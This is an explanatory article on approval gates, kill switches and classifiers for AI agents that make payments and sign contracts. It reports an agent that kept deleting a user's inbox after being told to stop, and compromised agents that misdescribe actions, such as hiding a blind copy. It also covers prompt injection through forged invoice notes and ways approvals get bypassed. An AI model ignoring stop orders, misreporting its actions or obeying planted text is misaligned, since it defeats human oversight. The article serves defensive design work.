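# Human confirmation and kill switches for AI agents that make payments and sign contracts

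## Why payments and signatures need controls outside the model

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. Many agents only read, search or draft. Others can pay invoices, place orders and sign documents, so their mistakes can move money or bind a company to a contract. Two controls let people oversee these actions: a confirmation step, where a person approves or rejects an action before it takes effect, and a kill switch, which stops an agent that is already acting. Both belong in the ordinary software around the model.

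### From text to payment

A language model only produces text, so it cannot move money on its own. The connection to the bank belongs to the harness, the program that feeds the model text and executes or refuses its tool calls. A tool call is a structured request for the harness to perform an action. For example, it might name the tool "send payment" and give an amount, an account number and a reference. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how engineers build these systems, describes a cycle in which the model receives a view of the current state, decides on an action, acts through a tool and observes the result, which then shapes its next decision.

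An accounts-payable agent at a hypothetical company is about to pay a supplier's $48,000 invoice, and the supplier's bank details have just changed. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have sent the new details. The agent is also about to sign a 12-month renewal of a supplier contract.

The payment would start with the harness giving the model the text of the invoice. The model replies with a request to pay $48,000 to the new account. The harness attaches the company's credential, meaning the key, token or session that lets software act on an account, and sends the order to the bank. The bank then debits the company. The renewal works the same way, with an electronic-signature service in place of the bank. Until the harness sends the order, nothing has changed outside the company's computers, and the harness could drop the request with no effect beyond a log entry.

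### Where the commit point falls

The commit point is the moment after which the agent's side can no longer reverse an action on its own. Money sometimes comes back later, but only if someone else cooperates or a court orders it. The commit point depends on the payment system and the jurisdiction.

The starting point for US bank transfers is Article 4-A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that each state enacts for itself. Under New York's version, which is in force, the sender can cancel a payment order without the bank's agreement until the bank accepts it, provided the notice gives the bank a reasonable opportunity to act (New York State Senate, *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*, 2025). After that, the sender needs the bank's agreement or a payment-system rule that allows cancellation. Once the recipient's bank has accepted the order, cancellation also requires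 that the order was unauthorised or a mistake of a listed kind (a duplicate, a payee with no right to the money, or too large an amount). By default, the sender also covers the bank's expenses for the attempt, including legal fees.

Under the New York text, when a company and its bank use a security procedure, a cancellation takes effect only if it passes that procedure or the bank agrees to it. A kill switch that disables the company's only working credential may therefore also disable its quickest way to cancel a pending payment.

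Fast payment systems leave hardly any time to reverse a payment. The Federal Reserve describes settlement on Fedwire, its real-time transfer service, as "immediate, final and irrevocable". Visions Federal Credit Union says in *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account* that a sender who enters the wrong account number on RTP or FedNow, two US instant-payment systems, has no guarantee of recovering the money.

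ACH payments, the batched transfers that US banks exchange under rules written by the association Nacha, can be reversed, but only within limits. According to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), a reversal must be made within five banking days of settlement, and the receiving bank is not obliged to process it and may return it for insufficient funds. Nacha's *Reversals* (2021) permits reversals only for duplicate payments, wrong amounts, certain wrong dates, or payments to the wrong account. According to Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement*, a receiving bank can also return a reversal it considers improper, though for a business account it must do so by the second banking day.

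The $48,000 probably wouldn't qualify if the new details turned out to be a fraudster's. The company could argue that it intended to pay the real supplier, but the receiving bank could answer that the money reached the account the company named. Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* classes vendor impersonation as payment under "false pretenses", which it separates from unauthorised payment. The company's bank may ask for the money back for any reason, but the receiving bank may refuse and only has to reply within ten banking days. If the receiving bank suspects fraud, it may return the payment without being asked, but it doesn't have to, and it has about two banking days to do so.

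UK law sets an earlier and simpler commit point for an ordinary transfer. Under regulation 83 of *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, which is in force, a payer generally cannot revoke an order once their own provider has received it.

A card payment goes through the payee, so it falls under a different part of regulation 83, which bars the payer from revoking the transaction after giving the payee consent to execute it. The corresponding EU rule, also in force, is Article 80(2) of the second Payment Services Directive, which the European Banking Authority (EBA) quotes in reply to a question about revocation. An agent that enters a card number at a checkout and confirms the order therefore passes the commit point within seconds. The company can then only seek a refund from the merchant or dispute the payment through the card issuer under the card network's rules. Such disputes suit cases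 of stolen cards and undelivered goods better than cases where the merchant delivered exactly what the company's own agent ordered.

An electronic signature doesn't pass through a bank that might stop it. Under general contract law, the commit point is acceptance, though details vary by jurisdiction. If the supplier has offered the renewal, the contract exists once the agent's signed acceptance reaches the supplier. If the company signs first, it can usually withdraw the document until the supplier signs. Once the contract exists, the company needs a termination clause, the supplier's consent, or a legal ground such as mistake or lack of authority to get out of it, and it may have to prove that ground in a dispute. In one respect, the renewal is easier to undo than the $48,000 payment to a fraudster, because the supplier is a known business with a relationship to protect and may agree to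 release the company.

### Three controls and what each can catch

A confirmation step, also called an approval gate, pauses an action before its commit point until a named person approves or rejects it. In the example, the harness would hold the $48,000 payment, show someone in finance the amount, the supplier and the changed account, and send the payment only if that person approves.

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts a class of actions when a measured limit is crossed, such as when the day's payments to recently changed accounts exceed a set total. It works without anyone watching, but a single payment of $48,000 may fall under the limit, in which case the breaker can stop only later payments. Zhou and colleagues describe simpler limits that production harnesses already enforce, such as maximum step counts, cost ceilings and timeouts. These restrict how long an agent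 runs and what it spends on computing, not what it pays suppliers.

A kill switch lets a person or monitoring system halt an agent and remove its power to act. It applies to everything the agent does, including renewing contracts and paying invoices. But someone or something must first detect a problem, and a single plausible invoice paid to the wrong account shows few signs of trouble.

So preventing the first bad payment depends mostly on the confirmation step, along with any harness rule that refuses a payment outright. Zhou and colleagues list two further patterns of human oversight. With escalation triggers, an agent runs freely until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation, sends the decision to a person. This is a confirmation step that applies only to flagged actions. The other pattern is review after the action, where people inspect results the agent has already produced.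 This works well for a draft or a code change, but review of a Fedwire payment comes after the commit point, when the company can only learn what it has lost.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enough

Telling the agent in its prompt never to pay a changed account without asking is simpler than building a control outside the model, but it resembles the kind of measure that machine-safety rules rank last. The EU Machinery Regulation of 2023 requires manufacturers first to eliminate hazards or minimise them by design, then to add protective measures, such as guards, against the remaining risks, and only then to inform users of any risks that are left. A since superseded edition of ISO's machine-safety standard (ISO, 2003) gives the reason for this order. Built-in measures are likely to remain effective, whereas guards may fail or people may defeat them, and people may not follow information.

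The regulation does not govern payment software. It concerns injury and damage to health, and although it has been law since 2023, its requirements become mandatory only on 20 January 2027, as Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023) notes. As an analogy it carries over quite well:

- Eliminating the hazard means giving the agent no power to pay. It prepares the $48,000 payment and a person releases it from a separate system. An opinion article in Gulf News from autumn 2026 makes the same point: a business can let an agent check invoices without also letting it pay them or edit the bank details on a supplier's record.
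- Guarding means a check in the harness that holds or refuses the payment.
- Warning corresponds to the sentence in the prompt. A warning label addresses a person and a prompt addresses a model, but both do nothing if the reader fails to comply. In February 2026 an agent went on deleting its user's inbox after the user had told it to stop.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) argues on security grounds that training alone can never guarantee that a model will resist text planted by an attacker. A model receives the deployer's instructions and the text of a supplier's invoice as one stream of tokens, the word fragments it processes. An outsider can forge any marker in that stream that shows which words carry authority. A fraudster who writes "finance has already verified the new account" on an invoice is therefore adding text to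 the same stream as the instruction to check the account. Training can make a model better at ignoring such text, and the paper accepts that it lowers the rate of successful attacks. The paper supports its claim with a theorem and a proof sketch, which assume that the system separates commands from data by content alone. The argument is best read as a careful restatement of an old lesson from attacks that smuggle commands into databases. The paper does not measure how often current models fail.

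Their remedy splits an action into three steps. The model proposes an action from a fixed list. Ordinary code, with no language model in it, then evaluates a function

σ(action, parameters, context) → {allow, deny}

and only if the answer is "allow" does a trusted adapter turn the proposal into a real call. For the invoice, the action is "pay supplier", the parameters are the amount and the account, and the context might include whether the account matches the one on file. A confirmation step in effect adds a third value, "hold", which lasts until a named person answers. The model's reasoning is not an input to σ, so persuasive text cannot talk the function round.

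A check in the harness works whatever the model does only if three conditions hold. First, every route to the bank must pass through the check. An agent that also has a browser with a live banking session can go around it, much like a machine guard that is easy to bypass, which the Machinery Regulation prohibits. Second, the check must fail closed, meaning that the harness refuses the action when the check is missing, late or broken. The regulation similarly requires that the failure of a component in a protective device stop the moving parts or keep them from starting. Third, the model must not be able to change the facts the check relies on. If the agent can edit the supplier record, it can enter a new account there before paying it, and the comparison with the account on file will pass.

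Even a perfect gate enforces only the written rule. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish authorization security, which prevents forbidden actions, from overall safety, which also covers harm from permitted ones. If the company's rule is "any known supplier, up to $50,000", the gate will let the $48,000 payment through. Someone has to anticipate changed bank details when writing the rule, and someone has to judge whether this change is genuine.

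The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". Manufacturers need not fit one where it would not reduce the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time. Similarly, stopping an agent after a wire transfer has settled does not reverse the payment, so a kill switch can only block payments that have not yet been sent.

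### What the controls cost

The most obvious drawback of human confirmation is delay. A payment that waits over a weekend for approval can miss an early-payment discount, and a renewal that waits too long can lapse. A harness that fails closed makes this worse by design, because it blocks even valid payments while the approver is on holiday.

Requiring confirmation also reduces the labour that the agent saves. If the invented company paid 600 invoices a month and a proper review took three minutes, approving every one would take 30 hours. Most of these reviews would find nothing wrong, and people who approve many harmless requests tend to become less attentive, a problem called approval fatigue. The harness can hold each payment until someone approves it, but it cannot ensure that the person checks the account number.

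The last drawback, false reassurance, is easier to miss. Gulf News describes a quiet dashboard that suggests a problem has ended while connected services are still processing earlier instructions. An approval button can also give false reassurance. A finance director who believes a colleague checks every changed account may drop the supplier phone call that used to catch the fraud. If the colleague is approving on reflex, the company is then less safe than before it had the button.

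## Which actions should wait for a person, and how well people review them

A confirmation step is worth the delay only if the reviewer notices bad requests. The evidence on how often reviewers do is fairly discouraging, though most of it comes from coding agents, which ask permission to run commands on a computer rather than to pay invoices.

### How often people catch a dangerous request

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment on the permission prompts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Each worked with the agent in a test environment and answered its prompts. Partway through the session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the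 tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier, a language model that checks a tool call before the harness executes it, blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, so the two checks together would have stopped 943. Testers also stopped a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

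With this many testers, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points either way. It is much less clear whether the figure applies to a finance department. The testers faced no consequences for a wrong click, whereas an accounts clerk could lose their job over one. The commands also came from programming, and recognising a destructive command takes different knowledge from recognising a wrong bank account. Anthropic also used these results to justify a product change. According to Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI tools, Anthropic's Cat Wu told an audience before the results came out that the main risks were "far lower than the average human reviewer".

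The drop from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't give the sizes of the two groups.

In real use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's individual permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. The 97% doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if 99% were harmless. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring another approach. Still, the gap suggests that users do engage when asked about the work as a whole. An accounts-payable agent could therefore present the week's payment run as one plan, with any changed bank accounts listed first.

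What the prompt shows also matters. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about an agent's requests in email, cloud documents and procurement. Half of the requests were malicious. Each person used one of four screens:

- With a short description of the action, people stopped 45.0% of the unsafe requests.
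- With the exact details of the tool call, they stopped 56.7%.
- With the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps as well, they stopped 67.5%.
- With the same facts arranged around one statement of what the action would bring about, they stopped 75.8%.

Most of the gain came from showing people the facts at all. The further gain from the log to the consequence statement could be chance, because only 20 people used each screen. People also took longer to decide with the more informative screens. The median time was 16 seconds with the short description, 39 with the log and 33 with the consequence statement. The share of legitimate requests that people refused rose from 8.3% with the short description to 14.2% with the consequence statement.

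Even the most basic of these screens did more than three times as well as the prompts in Anthropic's experiment. The different settings probably explain much of the gap. The volunteers only had to review requests, they faced just 12 real decisions, and half the requests were bad. Anthropic's testers were trying to code and had one bad prompt to find. A finance clerk with a queue of mostly genuine invoices seems more like Anthropic's testers.

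### Approval fatigue outside the laboratory

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for approval fatigue among people who review agent-written code changes in public software projects. It followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each reviewer's history to 42.4% in the last tenth, while written comments per review fell by 22%.

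The reviewers who became more approving of agents' code also commented less, and over the same months approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell. That fits fatigue, or at least trust that grew faster than anyone checked whether it was deserved. Agents may also have written better code by the end, in which case approving more of it was sensible. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and don't claim to have established the cause. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because queues grew.

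People also turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, attributes 105 of them partly to failures in user review. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A payment prompt would have the same flaw if it showed an account number but not that the number had recently changed.

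If attention runs out, asking more often can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works through a simple model of this. A reviewer who has already handled ℓ requests catches a dangerous one with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer is perfect for 25 requests, then loses two percentage points with each further request, and bottoms out at 20% after 65. Turan ran this on 125 deliberately difficult agent actions. When the system asked about all of them, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When it asked about only the riskiest 64%, the figure was 42%, because the reviewer was fresher for the requests that mattered.

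Under this model, an attacker can also get a bad payment approved by hiding it among routine requests. In Turan's simulation, when the system required confirmation for 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 filler requests. When it required confirmation for 26%, the attack never succeeded until there were roughly 100 filler requests.

All of these results follow from an assumed fatigue curve, and no human reviewers took part. The curve is also generous, since Turan assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything and an exhausted one still catches 20%, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about 17% near the start of a session. The exact figure for the best share of requests to escalate is therefore unreliable, but it is plausible that routine prompts use up attention reviewers will need when a bank account has changed.

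### The classifier that replaces routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an alternative to the product's default at the time, which was to ask the user before every file change and shell command. In auto mode, a classifier answers most of those prompts instead.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a classifier decides which of an agent's actions to block. The agent can read information and edit files inside the current project without a check. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and calls to outside services, in up to two stages. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs towards blocking. If this flags the action, the same model reviews it again, reasoning step by step before deciding. A blocked agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach, but after repeated blocks the decision goes back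 to a person.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness withholds the agent's explanations, so they can't influence the classifier's decision, and it withholds web pages and files, where attackers plant instructions. In the earlier example of the $48,000 invoice, a forged note saying that finance had verified the new account would never reach the classifier, but the classifier also couldn't determine whether the account number came from the supplier record or the forged invoice. Anthropic acknowledges that, in general, the classifier can't determine where the agent got a target that the user hasn't named.

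Anthropic published error rates in March 2026. The full process blocked about 40 of 10,000 ordinary actions (0.4%) by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as permission. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A similar classifier guarding payments would probably make the same kind of mistake, such as treating a manager's instruction to pay this month's invoices as permission to pay them into new accounts.

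Two later tests gave better results for the classifier, but both have limitations. Among real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a language model did the grading. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack agents with planted text, some aimed at financial fraud. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models even with the permission checks off, so the classifier had very little left to stop. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a less favorable result from an outside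 stress test, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. In its March article, it says auto mode is a poor substitute for actually checking each action. Irreversible payments need human review too. Auto mode's classifier differs from the rule check that Bhattarai and Vu propose, in which ordinary code decides without a language model. A company can use both, with code to enforce payment limits and a classifier to look for odd behaviour that the rules don't cover.

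### Deny, allow or ask

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a sorting rule they call the Approval Gate. The harness first compares an action with a list of things the agent may never do, and refuses any match. It then compares the action with a list of low-risk actions, and allows any match. Every other action goes to a person, including kinds of action that nobody anticipated. Because the harness checks prohibitions first, a broad permission such as "pay any known supplier" can't override them.

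Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do. For payments and contracts, five questions cover most of the ground:

- **Reversibility.** Can the company get the money back without the recipient's help? A Fedwire transfer deserves more caution than an order the bank hasn't yet accepted.
- **Amount.** How much could the company lose, after any likely recovery?
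- **New payee.** Has the company paid this account before? A familiar supplier with a new account counts as new.
- **Effect on third parties.** Would a mistake hurt people outside the decision, such as employees whose wages arrive late?
- **Length of commitment.** What does the contract cost over its whole term, including any automatic renewal? A $400 monthly subscription with a three-year minimum is a $14,400 decision.

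A finance team might sort some typical actions this way:

| Action | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a payment for someone else to release | Allow | No money moves |
| Pay $900 to an account used many times, matching a purchase order | Allow | Small and familiar |
| Pay $48,000 to a supplier's changed account | Ask | Large, new account, hard to recover |
| Sign a 12-month renewal | Ask | Binds the company for a year |
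| Cancel a service that other departments use | Ask | Affects people who had no say |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Deny | The agent could redirect later payments |
| Raise its own spending limit | Deny | The limit would stop meaning anything |

The agent is refused some actions outright partly to keep reviewers from approving them by mistake. If the agent has no good reason to edit bank details, asking for approval only gives a tired reviewer the chance to say yes. Claude Code has a similar category, which Anthropic calls hard denies, for actions such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

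Written thresholds are safer than relying on each reviewer's sense of what is risky. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in three roles. It called 45 of them safe as a cautious reviewer and 87 as a pragmatic one. Real people might agree more or less than this, but a company should settle such differences in writing before a payment depends on them.

Sorting actions can greatly reduce the number a person has to review. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype built by an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro. It automatically approved routine agent actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person. If the invented company's 600 monthly invoices split the same way, a person would review 60 of them. At three minutes each, that would take 3 hours a month instead of 30.

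### When asking pays for itself

Where to set the amount is a question of expected cost. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if a wrong one goes through, d the chance that the reviewer catches it, and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, the company pays c and still expects to lose p(1 − d)L to the errors that the reviewer misses. Asking is cheaper when

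pL > c + p(1 − d)L

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c

The break-even loss is therefore c / (p × d). Suppose one payment in a thousand is wrong (p = 0.1%) and a review costs $3 (three minutes of someone's time at $60 an hour). If the reviewer catches 13.6% of errors, asking for a review saves money only when a wrong payment would lose more than about $22,000. If the reviewer catches half, the threshold drops to $6,000.

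These inputs are illustrative. Nobody measured the catch rates on payments, and p varies a lot from one company to another. With p and c held fixed, the rates from the two experiments give a very wide range:

| Reviewer | Share caught (d) | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | $60,000 |
| Anthropic's testers overall | 13.6% | $22,000 |
| Anthropic's testers early in a session | about 17% | $18,000 |
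| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45.0% | $6,700 |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence statement | 75.8% | $4,000 |

Whether a $48,000 payment is worth reviewing therefore depends on the reviewer. A review that costs $3 saves an expected $6.53 if the reviewer catches 13.6% of bad payments, but only $2.40 if the reviewer catches 5%. In the second case, the company could stop asking for confirmation, but it would usually do better to send the reviewer fewer requests and show more on the screen.

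The answers to the five questions in the sorting rule affect L and p in the formula. Reversibility, amount and length of commitment change L, the money the company would fail to recover, which may be far less than the amount paid. Harm to third parties also belongs in L, although a company that counts only its own losses will leave it out. A new payee raises p. If 2% of changed-account requests were fraudulent, asking about the $48,000 payment would be worth $48 even with a reviewer who catches only 5% of frauds. Calling the supplier on a number already on file might cost $15 and catch 90% of the frauds, so the call would be worth $864. The approval screen should therefore probably require the call for changed accounts.

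The value of d also depends on what other checks run first. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and testers had stopped 6 of those, or about 5%. If a payment classifier and its reviewers performed the same way, the classifier would leave about 0.011% of payments wrong and the reviewer would catch one in twenty of them. The break-even loss would be roughly $530,000. When a good filter runs first, a reviewer who approves payments out of habit mostly gives the company someone to blame. A person is worth keeping if they have information the filter lacks, for instance that the supplier's finance director never sends account changes by email.

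The formula leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- **Rare ruinous losses.** It works with averages. If a company had $2 million in the bank, a one-in-a-million chance of losing all of it, with a reviewer who catches half of such errors, would justify only $1 of review. The owners would be right to ask anyway, because one bad draw would end the business. A cap on the largest payment that can go out without a person, whatever its estimated risk, deals with this.
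- **Good payments that people refuse.** In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people with the best screen refused 14.2% of legitimate requests. At that rate, a reviewer would hold up about 140 good payments for every bad one in a thousand. Reviewers who rarely see fraud would surely refuse fewer, but c should include the delay and annoyance of those mistakes.
- **Opponents who adapt.** The formula treats p as fixed. A fraudster who learns that the company reviews payments above $6,000 will send an invoice for $5,900.

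A company can measure d instead of guessing it by copying Anthropic's method. It occasionally slips a fake bad request into the queue, with the harness set never to send it, and the share that reviewers stop is the company's d. Yu and colleagues suggest two measures that take less work, which are rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals.

### Small payments add up

A threshold on single payments is easy to get under. With a limit of $6,000, twelve invoices of $4,000 to the same new account move $48,000 without anyone being asked to confirm. The same can happen without fraud if an agent misreads a delivery schedule and reorders the same $500 part every morning.

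The harness should therefore compare the limit with a running total. If S is what the agent has already requested within some period, and a is the new amount, the rule is to ask whenever

S + a > T

where T is the limit. One total is rarely enough. A daily total misses $1,000 a day for two months, so the company might also keep a total for each payee since its bank details last changed. The harness has to add each payment to the total when the agent requests it, before the bank settles it. Otherwise, several agents working in parallel could each see an empty total and spend the whole limit. And once the total passes T, asking about every further $20 payment would bring the fatigue straight back. The reviewer can instead approve a further allowance, on the condition that the harness enforces exactly what the reviewer approved.

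Another of Huang and Zhou's patterns, Blast Radius Control, addresses the general problem of actions that are safe individually but dangerous together. It uses nested limits, with spending caps among the outermost.

Checking one action at a time can also miss leaks of information. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A note planted in a vendor's document leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is permitted and the file name looks ordinary, so a check on that action alone finds nothing wrong.

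Their own monitor records where each file came from and compares the combined effect of the steps with the user's instructions. In a test, it caught 69 of 80 such violations, but only 16 when they removed its memory of earlier steps. The test assumed the monitor could see everything the agent did, and when the record had gaps, it caught only 51. A company whose agent can also pay by card through a browser would have the same problem, because those purchases might never reach the running total.

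### How current products decide when to ask

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 widely used agent systems as of April 2026, working from public documentation and incident reports. Fifteen of them could pause an action for a person's approval, but they differed widely in when they did so and what they showed:

| Product | When it pauses | What the reviewer sees |
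|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, default at the time | Before every shell command | The raw command, or the edits to a file |
| Manus, a general-purpose agent | Before every terminal command | Very little context |
| ChatGPT Actions | Before calls to outside services | Very little context |
| Cursor, a code editor | When it rates an action as high-risk | A summary with details on request, in the administrators' version |
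| Devin, a coding agent | After planning, and again when the code is ready | The plan, then the edits |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | When the agent's confidence is low | The action and an explanation of the risk |

Devin's approach is the closest to the plan reviews that users take seriously. For payments, however, a person might approve the plan "pay this month's suppliers" before anyone knows which accounts the agent will use, so the second checkpoint would have to show the final list. Microsoft's trigger seems less suitable because an agent fooled by a forged invoice may be quite confident. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets the reviewer edit a request as well as approve or reject it, which would help with a mistyped amount.

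The products also differ in how they reduce the number of prompts people see. OpenAI's Codex approves whatever stays inside a sandbox, a sealed-off area where commands can do little damage, and asks for approval only when an action would reach outside it. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that the same method cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Sandboxing doesn't work as well for payments, because every real payment reaches outside the sandbox. The most common shortcut is an "always allow" button. Wang and colleagues consider it the worst for long-term security, because each click permanently widens what the agent may do. If a clerk clicked "always allow" for a trusted supplier, the payment to that supplier's changed account would go through without a prompt.

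Wang and colleagues argued in April that no deployed system trusted a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe, and took this as evidence that people are indispensable. Practice has changed since then. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans. By 12 November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Agents that companies build with Anthropic's developer kit still start in manual mode, as does the configuration for US health data. In October, Anthropic also announced auto mode as the default in most of its Claude apps on three plans, although the data it published cover only Claude Code.

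The survey's list of triggers includes dangerous commands, sandbox boundaries, estimated risk and rules written by users. The list has no built-in trigger for the payment amount or a new payee. A company whose agent pays suppliers will probably have to add both to its own harness.

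## Tying an approval to the exact payment or document

Even if a reviewer checks a payment carefully before approving it, the bank order that software creates from the approval can differ from what the reviewer saw. The agent may have described the payment inaccurately, the account number may change after the approval, or the harness may send the same order twice. A sound approval must therefore specify one exact action and authorize only that action.

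### How an approval and an action come apart

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) draws on 17 security advisories from three deployed agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the software then did, even though nothing had changed. In the other 5, the software still treated the approval as valid after the facts it depended on had changed. The advisories show that both kinds of flaw occur in real products, but not how common they are.

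When an agent pays through a web page, the page can show one recipient while the person decides, then substitute another after the click, so a check that runs before the click will miss the swap. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes recording the recipient and amount at approval and comparing them with the outgoing request as the browser sends it. If either differs, the system aborts the payment and asks the person again.

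Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, audited the approval features in popular toolkits for building agents. In eight cases, they could measure whether the approval was tied to the exact action. Three passed, one passed in part, and four allowed a change to the action after approval. The OpenAI Agents SDK passed because it rejects a resumed run if the details differ from the approved ones. In five cases, restoring an earlier saved state let a single approval trigger the action twice. These results describe the toolkits' built-in features, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps.

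### A sound approval, step by step

Kodathala and colleagues propose a two-part test. An approval protects an action only if a compromised agent couldn't have produced the approval and the approval is tied to the exact action that runs. Typing "yes" in the agent's own chat window fails the first part because anyone who can write in that chat can answer. Approving everything in a session fails the second part because the approval isn't tied to a specific action.

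The harness first fixes the action's full terms. For the $48,000 invoice, these are the payee, account number, amount, currency, invoice number and latest payment date. The terms have to include the account number itself, because if they list only "supplier 1182" and the harness looks up the account when it pays, someone could edit the supplier record between approval and payment, and the payment would still match the approved terms.

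Ordinary code then displays the terms, because a reviewer who relies on the model's text may be approving a false description. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss, and the compromised agent blind-copies an outsider without mentioning it in its description. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved the request when shown the agent's description, but all refused it when shown a card that trusted code had built from the tool call.

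Across a wider set of attacks, the card raised the share the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't measure how alert a finance clerk would be, but even an alert clerk couldn't have spotted the blind copy from the agent's description.

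The code can also add facts that the tool call lacks, such as whether the company has paid that account before. The card can still show the agent's explanation, as long as it labels the explanation as untrusted.

Next, the harness records the reviewer's identity and decision, the time, the version of the rules in force and what the screen showed. The reviewer should answer through a channel the agent can't reach. In the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, the reviewer signs with a passkey, a cryptographic key on their phone, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature later. The phone doesn't display what it signs, though, so the reviewer relies on the approval page to show the right terms.

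A hash ties the decision to the terms. A hash function H, such as SHA-256, turns data of any length into a short fixed-length value:

h = H(terms in a standard format)

Changing one digit of the account number gives a different h, and nobody knows a practical way to find other terms with the same h. The format has to be standard because "48000" and "48,000.00" would also give different hashes. In Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample decimal numbers would hash differently in a checker written in another programming language. This fails closed, so it results in a refused payment rather than a wrong one. Storing amounts as whole cents avoids the problem.

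The approval also needs an expiry time and a unique number that the software marks as used when it starts the payment. Marking the number and starting the payment must be a single operation, or two simultaneous requests could use the same approval. A short expiry leaves less time for the facts to change, but creates more repeat requests for a reviewer who may already be tired.

Someone may withdraw an approval before it expires, so Santos-Grueiro proposes checking at the commit point that the approval is still in force and that the facts it was based on are still true. In his tests, agents that received no signal of a change mostly went ahead with the unauthorised action, even when they could have looked the change up.

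Finally, a separate component, often called an adapter, checks the record and executes the action. Only the adapter holds the credential. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) calls this credential confinement and explains the need for it with an example from programming. When a person approved a code change and merged it with their own login, the same person had both the authority to approve it and the ability to merge it. An agent may hold the login while the person reviews the change somewhere else, so the agent can merge it without waiting for an answer.

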